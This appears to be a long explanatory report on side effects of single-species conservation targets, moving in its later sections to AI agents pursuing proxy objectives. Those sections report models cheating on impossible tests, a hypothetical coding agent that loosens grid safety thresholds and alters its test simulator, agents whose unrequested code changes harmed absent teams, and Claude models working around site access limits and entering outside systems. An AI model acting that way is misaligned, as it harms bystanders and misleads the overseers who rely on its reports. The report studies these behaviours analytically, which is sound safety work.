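The size of a side effect is much harder to predict than its direction, because it depends on the strength of every interaction between species. On Macquarie Island, for example, managers seem to have underestimated the increase in rabbits. On Little Barrier Island, nobody could have predicted from a food web that rats would take far more petrel chicks on high ground than lower down.

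Timing is even harder to predict. The matrix −A⁻¹ gives only the final state, not how long the populations take to reach it. Forecasting the path also requires growth rates, and in real ecosystems the path depends on weather, disease and other management actions too. On Macquarie Island, rabbit numbers peaked at different times in different places.

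## How common is the harm, and what reduces it?

Nobody has counted the side effects of single-species targets across conservation, hunting, farming and fishing, so there is no overall rate. The best figures come from islands, where an eradication has a clear end point and conservationists have kept a global database of attempts since 2010.

Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, used the database to count 1,550 attempts to eradicate an invasive vertebrate on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of these, 88% succeeded, excluding unfinished attempts and islands that the animals later reinvaded. But an attempt counts as a success if the target species is gone, so the cat eradication on Macquarie Island counts as one regardless of what happened to the plants.

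### How native animals fared

Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to learn how native animals fared after eradications. They found that 596 populations of 236 species had benefited from 251 eradications on 181 islands. Only eight populations, of seven species, had declined after an eradication and failed to recover within the 3 to 17 years covered by the records. They expect four of those eight to recover fully with more time.

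Among populations already living on the islands, eight suffered lasting harm and 192 grew, so the share harmed was 4%. Comparing the eight with all 596 populations gives about 1%, but this understates the harm because an eradication can only harm a population that already lives there. People moved around 240 of the 596 to the islands, and another 160 or so, nearly all birds, arrived by themselves.

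In *Seabird population changes following mammal eradications on islands*, Brooke, Bonnaud and colleagues (2017) calculated growth rates for 181 seabird populations on 61 islands after successful mammal eradications. The median population grew by almost 12% a year, fast enough to double in about six years. But 23 populations declined and seven did not change.

Some of those 23 declines probably had nothing to do with the eradications, since fishing and changes in food at sea also affect seabirds. The team could not say how many, because it lacked data from similar islands where the invaders remained. The missing data also makes the gains harder to interpret. New colonies grew much faster than existing ones, which suggests that many of the birds came from elsewhere, as some of the lapwings on the English moors probably did.

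| Review | What it counted | Share that fared badly |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | All native animal populations with a recorded lasting response | 1% (8 of 604) |
| Jones and colleagues | Resident populations only | 4% (8 of 200) |
| Brooke and colleagues | Seabird populations after a successful eradication | 13% (23 of 181) |
| Prior and colleagues | Studies of removing an invasive species | 31%, including ecosystems that simply failed to recover |

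### Why some harm goes unrecorded

The lowest figures in the table come from Jones and colleagues, who did not count plants, changes to whole ecosystems, or invasive species that increased after an eradication. The damage to Macquarie's vegetation would not count as harm by their criteria.

The count also omits harm that managers later reversed. Jones and colleagues list four threatened species that recovered enough to move into a lower category of extinction risk. One is Cook's petrel, even though it fared badly on Little Barrier Island between the two eradications.

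Often nobody checked for harm. Jones and colleagues found only 22 studies, covering 63 species, that documented specific responses to an eradication, and few of those gave numbers. According to *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories*, monitoring is still rare after a team confirms that the invader is gone, and it generally covers only a few species.

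Poor monitoring also misses gains. Jones and colleagues predicted that 107 highly threatened species had benefited from eradications, but found recorded benefits for only 21 of them. Monitoring probably misses a larger share of the harm, though, because managers tend to monitor the species they hope to help. Several of the researchers worked for Island Conservation, which carries out eradications. Their count may still be right, but an independent count that included plants would be more convincing.

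Even Little Barrier Island's unusually good records are incomplete. At least 11 native vertebrates became more abundant after people removed the cats and rats. Traps caught 18 times as many skinks after the rats were gone as before. In 2013 researchers found the New Zealand storm petrel breeding on the island. The species had been presumed extinct for 110 years until it was rediscovered at sea a decade earlier. At least 14 of the 34 plant species that botanists monitored produced significantly more seedlings.

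Forest birds did less well. Counts of bellbirds, robins and parakeets were higher in 2013 to 2017 than in earlier decades, but counts of tūī, hihi, whiteheads and riflemen were lower, and the total did not change significantly. Competition between the birds or forest regrowth could explain the declines. Nobody monitored the island's two bat species before, during or after either eradication, so it is unknown whether their numbers rose or fell.

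### Islands with one invader, islands with several, and continents

Eradication is safest on an island with only one invasive animal species, because no other invasive animal can benefit from the removal. Introduced plants and native predators can still respond, but managers have fewer interactions between species to check.

The risk rises when several invaders interact, as Zavaleta and colleagues warned in 2001. Ballari and colleagues tested this by comparing how native species fared with two invasive vertebrates and with only one. On average, native species did slightly worse with only one. Removing an invader did not help on average in any group of studies. This makes sense if the two invaders had been hindering each other.

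The result rests on only eight studies. Most of their 128 observations concern fish, and only 15% come from islands. The average effect was small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation for fish and a quarter for mammals. Removing one invader can still help. Grey petrels, for example, returned to Macquarie Island while the rabbits, rats and mice were still there. But the result is a good reason not to assume that removing one invader will help.

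There is no comparable count for continents, where animals from the surrounding land can replace those that managers kill. Results can also differ between groups of native species. Tamarisk is an invasive shrub that grows along rivers in the western United States. *Eradication of invasive Tamarix ramosissima along a desert stream* reports that removing it increased the density of native fish at one Nevada spring. Along the Virgin River, in Nevada and Arizona, biological control killed most of the tamarisk at some sites, and seven common bird species declined there by at least 30%. Counting only fish or only birds could therefore lead managers to opposite conclusions about removing tamarisk.

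### Assessing the whole system first

Zavaleta and colleagues recommended making eradication part of a wider process of assessment and restoration. Managers would work out what the invader eats, what eats it, and whether it now does something that a lost native species used to do. The last question matters because a food web may not show, for example, that birds nest in an invasive shrub.

Many invasive species have benefits as well as harms. *The EICAT+ framework enables classification of positive impacts of alien taxa* proposes a standard way to record the benefits, partly so that managers can anticipate what they might lose by removing a species. It cites a review of 87 marine invaders with large effects, 63 of which had both harmful and beneficial effects. The review counted benefits to people as well as to wildlife, so the figure does not show how often removing an invader would hurt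 native species.

Even a simple assessment can save money. On Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific, black rats ate the seeds of introduced coconut palms. After people eradicated the rats, native trees recovered, but the palms also spread, and they make poor nesting habitat for seabirds. A list of what the rats ate would have identified this problem. Controlling the palms now costs more than $2.2 million, according to *An invasive appetite*, and would have cost less if managers had started before removing the rats.

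The same study made such a list for the house mice on Sand Island, another Pacific seabird island, before their planned eradication. The mice eat at least two invasive plants, a tree and a grass, so the researchers advise controlling invasive species like these before removing the mice. Doing so is a cheap way to have a second control ready, which Macquarie's managers lacked when the rabbit virus ran out.

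It is harder to show that assessments reduce harm in general. Most of the evidence comes from cases where people worked out afterward what an assessment would have revealed, and hindsight makes the important link look more obvious than it was. Models can help, but their forecasts are often ambiguous.

### Choosing the order

Managers moved most of the golden eagles off Santa Cruz Island before hunters killed 5,036 pigs there in about 15 months. They did this so that eagles left without pigs to eat would not turn to the last foxes. As few as seven eagles could have caused the foxes' original collapse, and at least six pairs were nesting on the island.

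The pair of eagles that escaped capture gives some idea of what might have happened in the other order. In June 2006, when only about 264 foxes lived on the island, the pair's nest held the remains of 13. If six pairs had fed in the same way, they would have taken about 30% of the foxes. The fox population had been growing by about 14% a year, so it would probably have collapsed again.

Collins and colleagues think the pair ate more foxes because the pigs were gone. Pigs had been about 20 times as common as foxes before they disappeared, and the pair nested in the same canyon before and after. Collins and colleagues find two other explanations less likely: foxes were becoming more common, and the removal of other eagles may have opened up better hunting grounds. The evidence comes from one nest, but golden eagles elsewhere also turn to other animals when their main prey becomes scarce.

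One of the remedies may have had its own side effect. People released 61 bald eagles on Santa Cruz between 2002 and 2006, and some hoped the birds would keep golden eagles from nesting. Researchers later found bald eagle feathers beside dead foxes on neighbouring Santa Rosa Island, so the bald eagles may be killing foxes too, although the foxes were still recovering.

The lesson from Santa Cruz is to remove a predator before the prey that sustains it. Where two invasive predators compete, the usual advice is to remove the smaller one first, so that it can't multiply once the larger one is gone. *Niche partitioning in a guild of invasive mammalian predators* supports eradicating stoats first in New Zealand if managers can't deal with every invasive predator at once. According to the paper, though, the stoats' invasive prey might then increase by an unknown amount.

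These two rules conflict when the smaller predator is also food for the larger one. On Little Barrier Island, the cats ate both rats and petrels. Removing the rats first would have prevented a surge in rats, but the cats might then have eaten more petrels. Neither order is clearly safe in such a case, which is the best argument for removing both species together.

### Removing several invaders together

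Brooke and colleagues found that seabird populations grew faster where people had eradicated several invasive mammals during one restoration project. This is the best general evidence for removing invasive mammals together, but it is not conclusive, because islands with several invaders may have started with more depleted colonies, which left more room for growth.

Removing species one at a time can also delay other conservation work. Managers took kākāpō, a flightless parrot, to Little Barrier Island in 1982, two years after the last cats were gone. Rats kept preying on the nests, and managers moved the birds off the island in 1998. They brought the birds back in 2012, eight years after the rat eradication.

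Joint removal isn't always possible. Teams could not spread bait by helicopter over large islands until the 1990s, long after the campaign against Little Barrier's cats. Joint removal can also partly fail. Spatz and colleagues report success rates of 88% for rats but only 73% for mice. At those rates, about a quarter to a third of projects against both would fail to remove at least one of them, depending on how often the two failures coincide.

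### Monitoring other species

The project to eradicate rodents from Australia's Lord Howe Island, which began in 2019, is a recent test of removing several invaders at once. Before it began, O'Dwyer, Carlile and colleagues put cameras on the nests of black-winged petrels and found that ship rats were a major cause of nest failure (*Changing fortunes of the Black-winged Petrel Pterodroma nigripennis*, 2022). In 2017 the petrels' breeding success was as low as 2.5%, compared with 47.5% on Phillip Island, which has no rodents. After the rodents were removed, it was 67% in 2020 and 50% in 2021.

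Two native birds then put pressure on the petrels. The Lord Howe woodhen, a predatory rail found nowhere else, became more numerous, and little shearwaters competed with the petrels for burrows. O'Dwyer and colleagues doubted that the early success would last, although they still expected hundreds more petrels to join the breeding population each year. The fall from 67% to 50% is consistent with their concern, but two seasons are too few to establish a trend, and 50% is slightly better than the figure from Phillip Island.

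Something similar may have happened on islands in southern New Zealand, where people eradicated ship rats in the early 2000s. The rats had probably been competing with weka, a native bird, for food and eating their eggs or chicks. *Effects of a native avian predator (weka; Gallirallus australis) and colony density* reports that 62% of sooty shearwater nests succeeded at two sites on the island of Taukihepa, compared with 81% at three sites in 2003, before the rats were gone. Weka may have become a greater threat to the shearwaters, but breeding success also changes from year to year with conditions at sea, and the researchers say that little can be inferred from so few seasons.

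Monitoring should therefore include native species that might increase, as well as those that managers hope to help, and it has to continue for a long time. Brooke and colleagues recommend at least ten years for seabirds, because some albatrosses don't breed until they are more than ten years old. Few funders will pay for that long, even though one well-timed visit a year can be enough. Publishing results that show no effect also helps, because most reviews miss them. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* reports that after a recent rat eradication in Brazil, a native lizard and a threatened seabird increased quickly, while land crabs seemed unaffected.

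Counting reduces harm only if someone acts on the results. Parks staff on Macquarie counted rabbits throughout the outbreak, but full funding to remove them came only after numbers had peaked. A trigger for action, agreed and funded in advance, might have shortened that delay. For example, managers could have decided in 1998 to release money for poisoning or a second virus if the rabbit count doubled. None of the global reviews compares projects with and without triggers, so the argument for them relies on examples like this one.

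Managers also need an acceptable response to a trigger. On Lord Howe, they might decide to act if the petrels' breeding success stayed below Phillip Island's for three seasons. They could hardly cull woodhens, which they are also trying to protect, but they could try adding nest boxes to ease the competition for burrows, as people did for a rare storm-petrel on the islet of Praia in the Azores. If nothing like that worked, they would have to accept fewer petrels in exchange for more woodhens.

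### Several indicators, or limits

Managers could also replace the single target with a set of indicators, such as the numbers of several birds, reptiles and plants. However, averaging the indicators can hide a steep decline in one species. If five bird species each increase by 30% and one plant declines by 90%, the average change is a 10% increase, so an agency using the average could report success while the plant was close to disappearing.

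Managers can use limits to avoid this problem. They keep the original target but also set a minimum for each of the other species, so a gain in one can't make up for a loss in another. Some fishery managers already do this by leaving a fixed share of a forage species for its predators.

Successful projects would often breach strict limits, such as a rule that no species may decline. In Brooke and colleagues' data, about one seabird population in eight declined after a successful eradication. If those declines were independent, an island with six seabird species would have a better than even chance of at least one declining. Managers need to allow for normal variation, so they will notice some real harm late.

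Stopping an eradication partway can waste the whole effort. If a team has killed 95% of the rats and stops because a limit is breached, the survivors will breed and the population may soon return to its original size. A fishing fleet can respond to a breach by catching less the next year, but in an eradication it usually makes more sense to add a second measure, such as rabbit control, than to stop the first.

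Limits don't protect a species that nobody thought to include, such as the bats on Little Barrier Island. A longer list is safer, but it costs more to monitor and gives people who disagree about a project more results to argue over. With one target, everyone at least knows whether the agency has met it.

### The cost of waiting

All of these precautions take time, and the invader keeps doing damage in the meantime. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* models the loss of threatened vertebrates from islands worldwide and estimates that controlling or eradicating the relevant mammals could prevent 41–75% of the predicted losses. Even the lower end of this modelled range is far above any of the rates of recorded harm to native animals. The two kinds of figure aren't strictly comparable, though, because the predicted losses are of whole populations, while the recorded harm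 includes populations that only shrank.

This makes waiting for certainty hard to defend as a general policy. Little Barrier's rats kept destroying petrel nests throughout the long delay before their eradication. On Santa Cruz, moving the eagles first took about seven years, and the foxes were down to about 137 in 2001. That wait was probably worth it, because removing the pigs sooner could have made things worse. Waiting is much less useful when managers have no plan for how to use the time.

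The harm from delay also depends on the island. According to the same model, managing invasive mammals on small, dry islands could halve the risk that highly threatened birds and mammals disappear from them, but it may do little on large, wet islands. Managers of a large, wet island with several interacting invaders usually have time for a longer assessment. If rats are eating the last colony of a seabird on a small, dry island, managers would do better to remove the rats now and watch closely for other species that increase afterwards.

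## Would an AI with a narrow objective cause the same kind of harm?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Its principals, the people it acts for, can rarely write down everything they care about. They therefore give it a proxy objective, a measurable goal that covers only part of what they value. A single-species target is a goal of this kind, and the argument that proxy objectives are dangerous runs along similar lines:

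1. The objective covers only some of the things that people value.
2. The agent optimises the objective, which means that it pursues the highest score it can reach.
3. The things left out are linked to the things included, so changing one changes the other.
4. The agent may therefore destroy the things left out.

Each step is plausible, but the conclusion is only that harm is possible. The links in step 3 can also be helpful. For example, gamekeepers who killed foxes and crows to protect grouse also helped lapwings and curlews. To show that harm is likely, one has to explain why the links would usually harm whatever the objective leaves out.

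### A model of an incomplete objective

One explanation is that everything people value draws on the same limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this idea mathematically. The state of the world is a list of attributes, and people prefer more of each. Limited resources constrain how much of all the attributes can exist at once, and each attribute has a minimum level. The agent's objective counts only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise its score.

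They first prove that if the agent's changes eventually settle into a stable state, every attribute the objective ignores ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes. This would increase the agent's score, so the state could not have been stable.

People might still be better off overall if they gain more from the attributes in the objective than they lose from the others. A second theorem gives the condition under which they eventually lose, which is that they cannot keep trading one attribute for another forever without breaking the constraint or reaching a state they consider bad. This tends to be true when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. Under this condition, optimising any fixed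 objective that leaves out an attribute eventually pushes the true value below any given level, as long as some ignored attribute can fall far enough.

Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero. The best result is 5 for each, because 4 × 25 = 100, which gives a true value of 20. An agent that counts only revenue and engagement raises each to 7.07 and leaves nothing for the others, so the true value is 14.1. An agent that counts only revenue raises it to 10, and the true value is 10.

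Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. Suppose the site starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 80, so there is some spare capacity. If the agent uses that up first and then takes equally from diversity and well-being, the results are:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Agent's score | True value |
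|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Gains cancelled out | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For much of the process, the agent does what its principals would want. The final stage is the most wasteful because it destroys the remaining diversity and well-being to raise the score by 1%. Similarly, in the invented fishery, giving up 4% of the maximum catch was enough to save the seabird. But if the site had started with 3 of everything, for a true value of 12, even the agent's final state would be an improvement.

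The example can't show the unlimited losses described in the second theorem. The constraint uses squares, so an attribute below zero would take up capacity again, and the agent would stop at zero even without a floor.

### Does the model cover the right objectives?

The philosopher Sven Neth agrees that optimising a proxy often ends badly but thinks the second theorem explains this poorly. *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, in which an agent that maximises only happiness ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if the agent started with 3 units of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. Both cases meet the theorem's condition, so the theorem can't explain why only the first turns out badly.

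The condition also excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level. Yet an agent can do great harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, which holds when some ignored attribute is above its floor today and every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Under this condition, the first theorem implies that full optimisation ends worse than doing nothing. A wildlife agency could apply this test by asking whether any number of deer would make up for losing a particular species.

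This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the website example, the other three attributes could reach 5.8 each with no diversity, for a true value of 17.3. That is more than the 16 the site started with, so the condition fails, but the agent still makes things worse. Like both theorems, Neth's argument concerns only the long run and does not show how soon the harm would arrive.

Neth also points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mainly describe objectives that leave attributes out. An objective could also include every attribute but weight them wrongly, or measure something that is only correlated with what people value. The first theorem still applies to a correlated measure, but when an objective includes every attribute, there is no omitted attribute to fall to its minimum.

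*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an objective can fail even when it includes everything that matters. In its example, an agent runs a restaurant and counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. The agent can score highest by giving up satisfaction altogether to serve as many meals as possible, even under some objectives that always reward more of both.

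They prove that an objective of this kind can lead to any state in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. On the website, the worst such state has one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero. A badly weighted objective that counts all four attributes can therefore end at a true value of 10, less than the 14.1 reached by an objective that ignores two of them.

The harm depends heavily on how wrong the weights are, though. If the agent adds up the four attributes but counts revenue twice, the true value is 18.9, close to the best possible 20. If it counts revenue ten times, the true value is 12.8. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful objectives exist, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show designers are likely to choose one.

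The same caution applies to Cross and colleagues' most alarming result. However strict the test of an agent's values, unless it requires a perfect match with people's, some set of values will pass it and lead to the worst possible outcome. The proof takes values that match people's almost everywhere and adds a narrow spike that rates the worst state as the best. They admit that such values are not particularly natural, and expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to match people's well. The result is a reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but it does not show how likely training is to produce such harmful values.

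### How an AI agent differs from a wildlife manager

Of the wildlife management cases, fisheries match the model most closely. Seabirds can't eat the fish that boats catch, so a larger catch leaves them less food. Grouse moors are similar because an estate can't offer shooters the grouse that hen harriers eat. In both cases the harm helps meet the target, so people who pursue the target harder have a reason to do more harm.

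The damage on Macquarie Island was different because it was a by-product. However much the loss of the cats contributed to the rabbit outbreak, the rabbits' damage to the plants did not help managers get rid of the cats. By-products can also be good, and removing the cats let grey petrels return. If the first theorem described eradications, every species outside the target would decline as far as it could, but most recorded native populations on islands have gained from eradications. The theorem's assumption of a shared limit often fails in food webs, where one species can feed or shelter another and both can increase together.

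Managers also usually have a point at which to stop. Once an island has no cats, they have met their target. An agent that maximises revenue has no such point, and keeps going through the last row of the table. This difference between people and machines doesn't always hold, because a designer can give an AI agent a fixed target, and a fishery that aims for the largest sustainable catch is trying to maximise something. Side effects can also continue after managers stop. On Little Barrier Island, the petrels' breeding success was low for two decades after managers had removed the last cat.

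The people who set a target also care about things the target leaves out. Governments paid to remove the rabbits, rats and mice from Macquarie Island because they cared about the island, although the plan to eradicate its cats didn't oblige them to. An agent whose only objective was to reduce the number of cats would have had no reason to remove the other animals. How much real AI agents differ from people in this way depends on whether they have only the objective in their instructions or also learn other values in training.

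An AI agent might know far more ecology than a wildlife manager, but this would prevent only the side effects that work against its own goal. China's leaders wanted more grain, and Montana's wildlife department wanted more salmon. In both cases the side effects defeated the target, so a well-informed agent with the same goal would have left the sparrows alone and kept the shrimp out of the lake. On a grouse estate, however, killing harriers can increase the number of grouse. An agent that counted only grouse would have no reason to spare the harriers, and the more it knew about what they eat, the better it could work out how many extra grouse it would get by killing them.

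### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people update an agent's objective at regular intervals. Each time, they would check the state of the world and tell the agent to work on whichever attributes would add the most value for the resources required. On the website, people would start by asking for more revenue and engagement, then change the instruction when all four attributes reached 5. In the model, small steps of this kind always improve matters, provided that the agent doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can respond, and lets people change its objective.

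(They also consider an agent that leaves every ignored attribute as it found it. Penalties for side effects are an attempt to approximate this.)

Neth objects that this plan requires people to measure every attribute and what it is worth, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things start getting worse and then looking for a better objective. People would only have to judge whether life is improving, though even that can be hard when effects are delayed or have several possible causes.

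On Macquarie Island, rabbit numbers took years to peak, and ecologists still disagree about why they rose. An AI agent can act much faster than rabbits breed, so the people supervising it may have far less time to notice a problem and agree on its cause.

### Is competence the danger?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that an agent with a flawed objective is dangerous because it is good at pursuing that objective. A robot that moves at random will probably just fall over, but one far more capable than any person could rearrange the world to suit an objective that has nothing to do with what people want.

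Their more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The looser thresholds do reduce outages, but they risk a catastrophic blackout. Altering the simulator only makes the test results misleading, much as an agency might distort its survey by dropping the worst plots.

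The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They estimate how much information a designer would need to supply to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent. This is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must identify. The designer needs alternatives because most safe outcomes turn out to be unachievable. For the coding agent, they suggest this could come to millions or billions of terabytes.

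That estimate relies on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version puts similar outcomes into groups of equal value, but knowing the value of one group still reveals nothing about the next. People learn much more than this from a single case. Someone who knows that a blackout is bad in one town can safely assume that it is bad in others. If AI agents can generalise in the same way, designers would need to supply much less information.

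Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can produce better results than none, even with a flawed objective. The website follows this pattern, with the true value highest when the agent's score is 10, well below the maximum.

Some of the ecological evidence fits their claim about competence. In Victoria, cats tended to increase more where managers had baited foxes more thoroughly. But incompetence also did harm, as when the failed baiting of Macquarie in 2010 killed hundreds of native birds without eradicating any of the target species. Mao's campaign against sparrows was highly effective at killing birds, but it was based on a false belief about harvests. For an agent of ordinary ability, mistakes are likely to matter at least as much as skill.

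NIST, the US standards institute, describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic made versions of common AI tests that were impossible to pass honestly. Some leading language models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. This supports the idea that a flawed objective is riskier in a more capable system, but cheating on a test is more like altering the simulator than harming a bystander.

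### Fishing rules that AI has learned

Researchers have already used AI to set catches in simulated fisheries. Their method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. In *Pretty Darn Good Control*, Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) trained a program on a model with three interacting species. They rewarded it for a large long-term catch and for keeping the stocks above a minimum level.

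When boats fished two of the three species, the learned rule caught more overall, with fewer near-extinctions, than the standard rules, which catch a fixed share of the stock each year or stop fishing below a fixed stock size. It adjusted how much of each species to leave in the sea according to the numbers of the others. An optimiser can therefore do less harm to an ecosystem than a simpler rule if its reward includes suitable limits. But the model assumed that fish counts were perfect, fishing cost nothing and prices were steady, and the limits could not protect a species the model left out, such as a seabird.

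In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) developed harvest rules for walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta, Canada. They tried three rewards: the largest total catch, a steady catch from year to year, and a catch of big "trophy" fish, with smaller ones counting for nothing. None of the three counts other species in the lake. The researchers note that the people affected are normally involved in choosing objectives, but that involving them was outside the scope of the study.

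One of them was Carl Walters, who had led the 2005 simulations in which fishing every stock at its own best rate damaged whole food webs. Researchers who know about side effects evidently still use a narrow reward when they are studying something else. Both learned rules existed only in simulations, so they show what designers leave out but not that any lake or sea was harmed.

### AI agents that harm people outside the task

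Better evidence of harm comes from experiments with agents built on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put pairs of agents to work on shared computer code. Each agent earned points only for its own tasks and could edit only its own files. An agent that needed a change to the other's files was supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer became unavailable after two practice tasks.

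The agents often made changes for each other even though they earned nothing by it. In some tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's software, but a safe alternative always existed. In these tasks, 43.7% of the agents' favours harmed the absent team.

This resembles a side effect of a single-species target. The agents completed their work, and the harm fell on someone their score didn't count. They weren't told about the absent team's losses, so ignorance probably caused some of the harm. The researchers designed these tasks to contain a trap, so the 43.7% is not a rate for ordinary offices.

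The share of favours that did harm varied greatly between models. Depending on the practice tasks, it was 43–75% with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, 52–70% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25–50% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and at most 1.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. All four models worked for the same points, so a narrow objective does not by itself determine how an agent treats everyone else. The favours are further evidence of this, since an agent that cared only about its score would not have done them.

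The researchers then tried three ways to reduce the harm, using GPT-6 Luna and only tasks with traps. In one, they penalised favours that harmed the absent team. In the other two, the agents received reports of what had broken, with either a list of recently edited files or the exact code responsible. The last column shows the share of all tasks that ended in a harmful favour, which is the product of the first two results.

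| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Report listing edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Report identifying the exact code | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, partly because the agents helped each other less. Precise reports made each favour safer, but the agents did more favours, so the total harm was about the same as with the penalty. Neither approach eliminated the harm, and both required the researchers to know in advance whom the favours might hurt. Macquarie's managers would have needed the same kind of knowledge to write a penalty for damage to plants.

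In a separate test, telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped them from helping other agents at all. The agents that would have helped still finished their own work, but the ones that needed help were stuck.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases outside simulated workplaces, in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form and working around limits on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

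These actions are more like a gamekeeper killing harriers than like the loss of plants on Macquarie. Each limit that a model worked around was blocking its task, so ignoring the limit served the objective. Anthropic had earlier found something similar in more serious incidents, in which Claude models entered outside companies' systems during security tests that the models had been told were simulations. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes Anthropic blaming poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

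Such incidents seem rare so far. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity found four break-ins and nothing else as serious. These figures don't show how often models cause harm when they have the opportunity, because only 9.2 million of the records showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, and in many of those the model may never have had a reason to exceed what it was allowed to do.

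## Could penalising an AI's side effects prevent such harm?

One proposed remedy is to penalise an AI agent for its side effects. Designers would write an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world, and subtract the score from the agent's reward. They would then need to specify only the task, and the penalty would discourage damage that nobody had thought to forbid.

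### A general penalty for change

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they could never list everything else the robot might break. A penalty on all change, or a limited "budget" of change, would cover the things they forgot. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect what people want.

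Penalising all change is reasonable in a furnished room, but much less so on an island where sealers left cats and rabbits, because managers go there to change the status quo. Most recorded native populations have benefited from island eradications, so such a penalty would mostly have penalised beneficial changes.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked the idea out for very powerful systems. Their agent maximises:

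U = u − μR

u is the score for the task, R is the size of the agent's impact, and μ sets how much the impact counts. To measure R, they would compare the world with one in which nobody had switched the AI on, using millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would disturb many of these. An AI that ruined the vegetation of one remote island might disturb none, so this version guards against a takeover better than against damage like Macquarie's.

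### A simple penalty on an island

The four-species example used earlier to explain forecasting shows what a penalty might do in a food web. Managers hold cats one unit lower, and b, the harm that rabbits do to petrels, is now 0.5. In the long run rabbits rise by 0.4, plants fall by 0.2 and petrels rise by 0.3. Suppose the penalty adds up every change outside the target, whatever its direction:

penalty = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9

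A third of this penalty comes from the recovery of the petrels, which was the managers' reason for removing the cats. If b were 2, the penalty would still be 0.9, although petrels would fall by 0.3. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates the same weakness with a chemical plant. An agent penalised for the mass of waste it releases might choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen.

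The penalty is still somewhat useful. If the agent also holds rabbits at their old level, the plants don't change, petrels rise by 0.5, and the penalty falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The agent therefore has a reason to control rabbits, which is what Macquarie needed. But the remaining 0.5 comes entirely from the petrels' recovery, which was the purpose of the project, and the agent could cut it to zero by killing petrels until they were back to their old number. The cats would still be gone, so the agent would have met its target. Researchers call this offsetting, which means undoing an action's consequences to reduce the penalty.

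Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't solve this. Suppose removing the cats is worth 1 to the agent, controlling rabbits costs 0.2, killing the extra petrels costs 0.1, and λ is the weight. The agent chooses the plan with the highest score:

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Remove cats | 1 − 0.9λ |
| Remove cats and control rabbits | 0.8 − 0.5λ |
| Remove cats and kill the extra petrels | 0.9 − 0.6λ |
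| Remove cats, control rabbits and kill the extra petrels | 0.7 |

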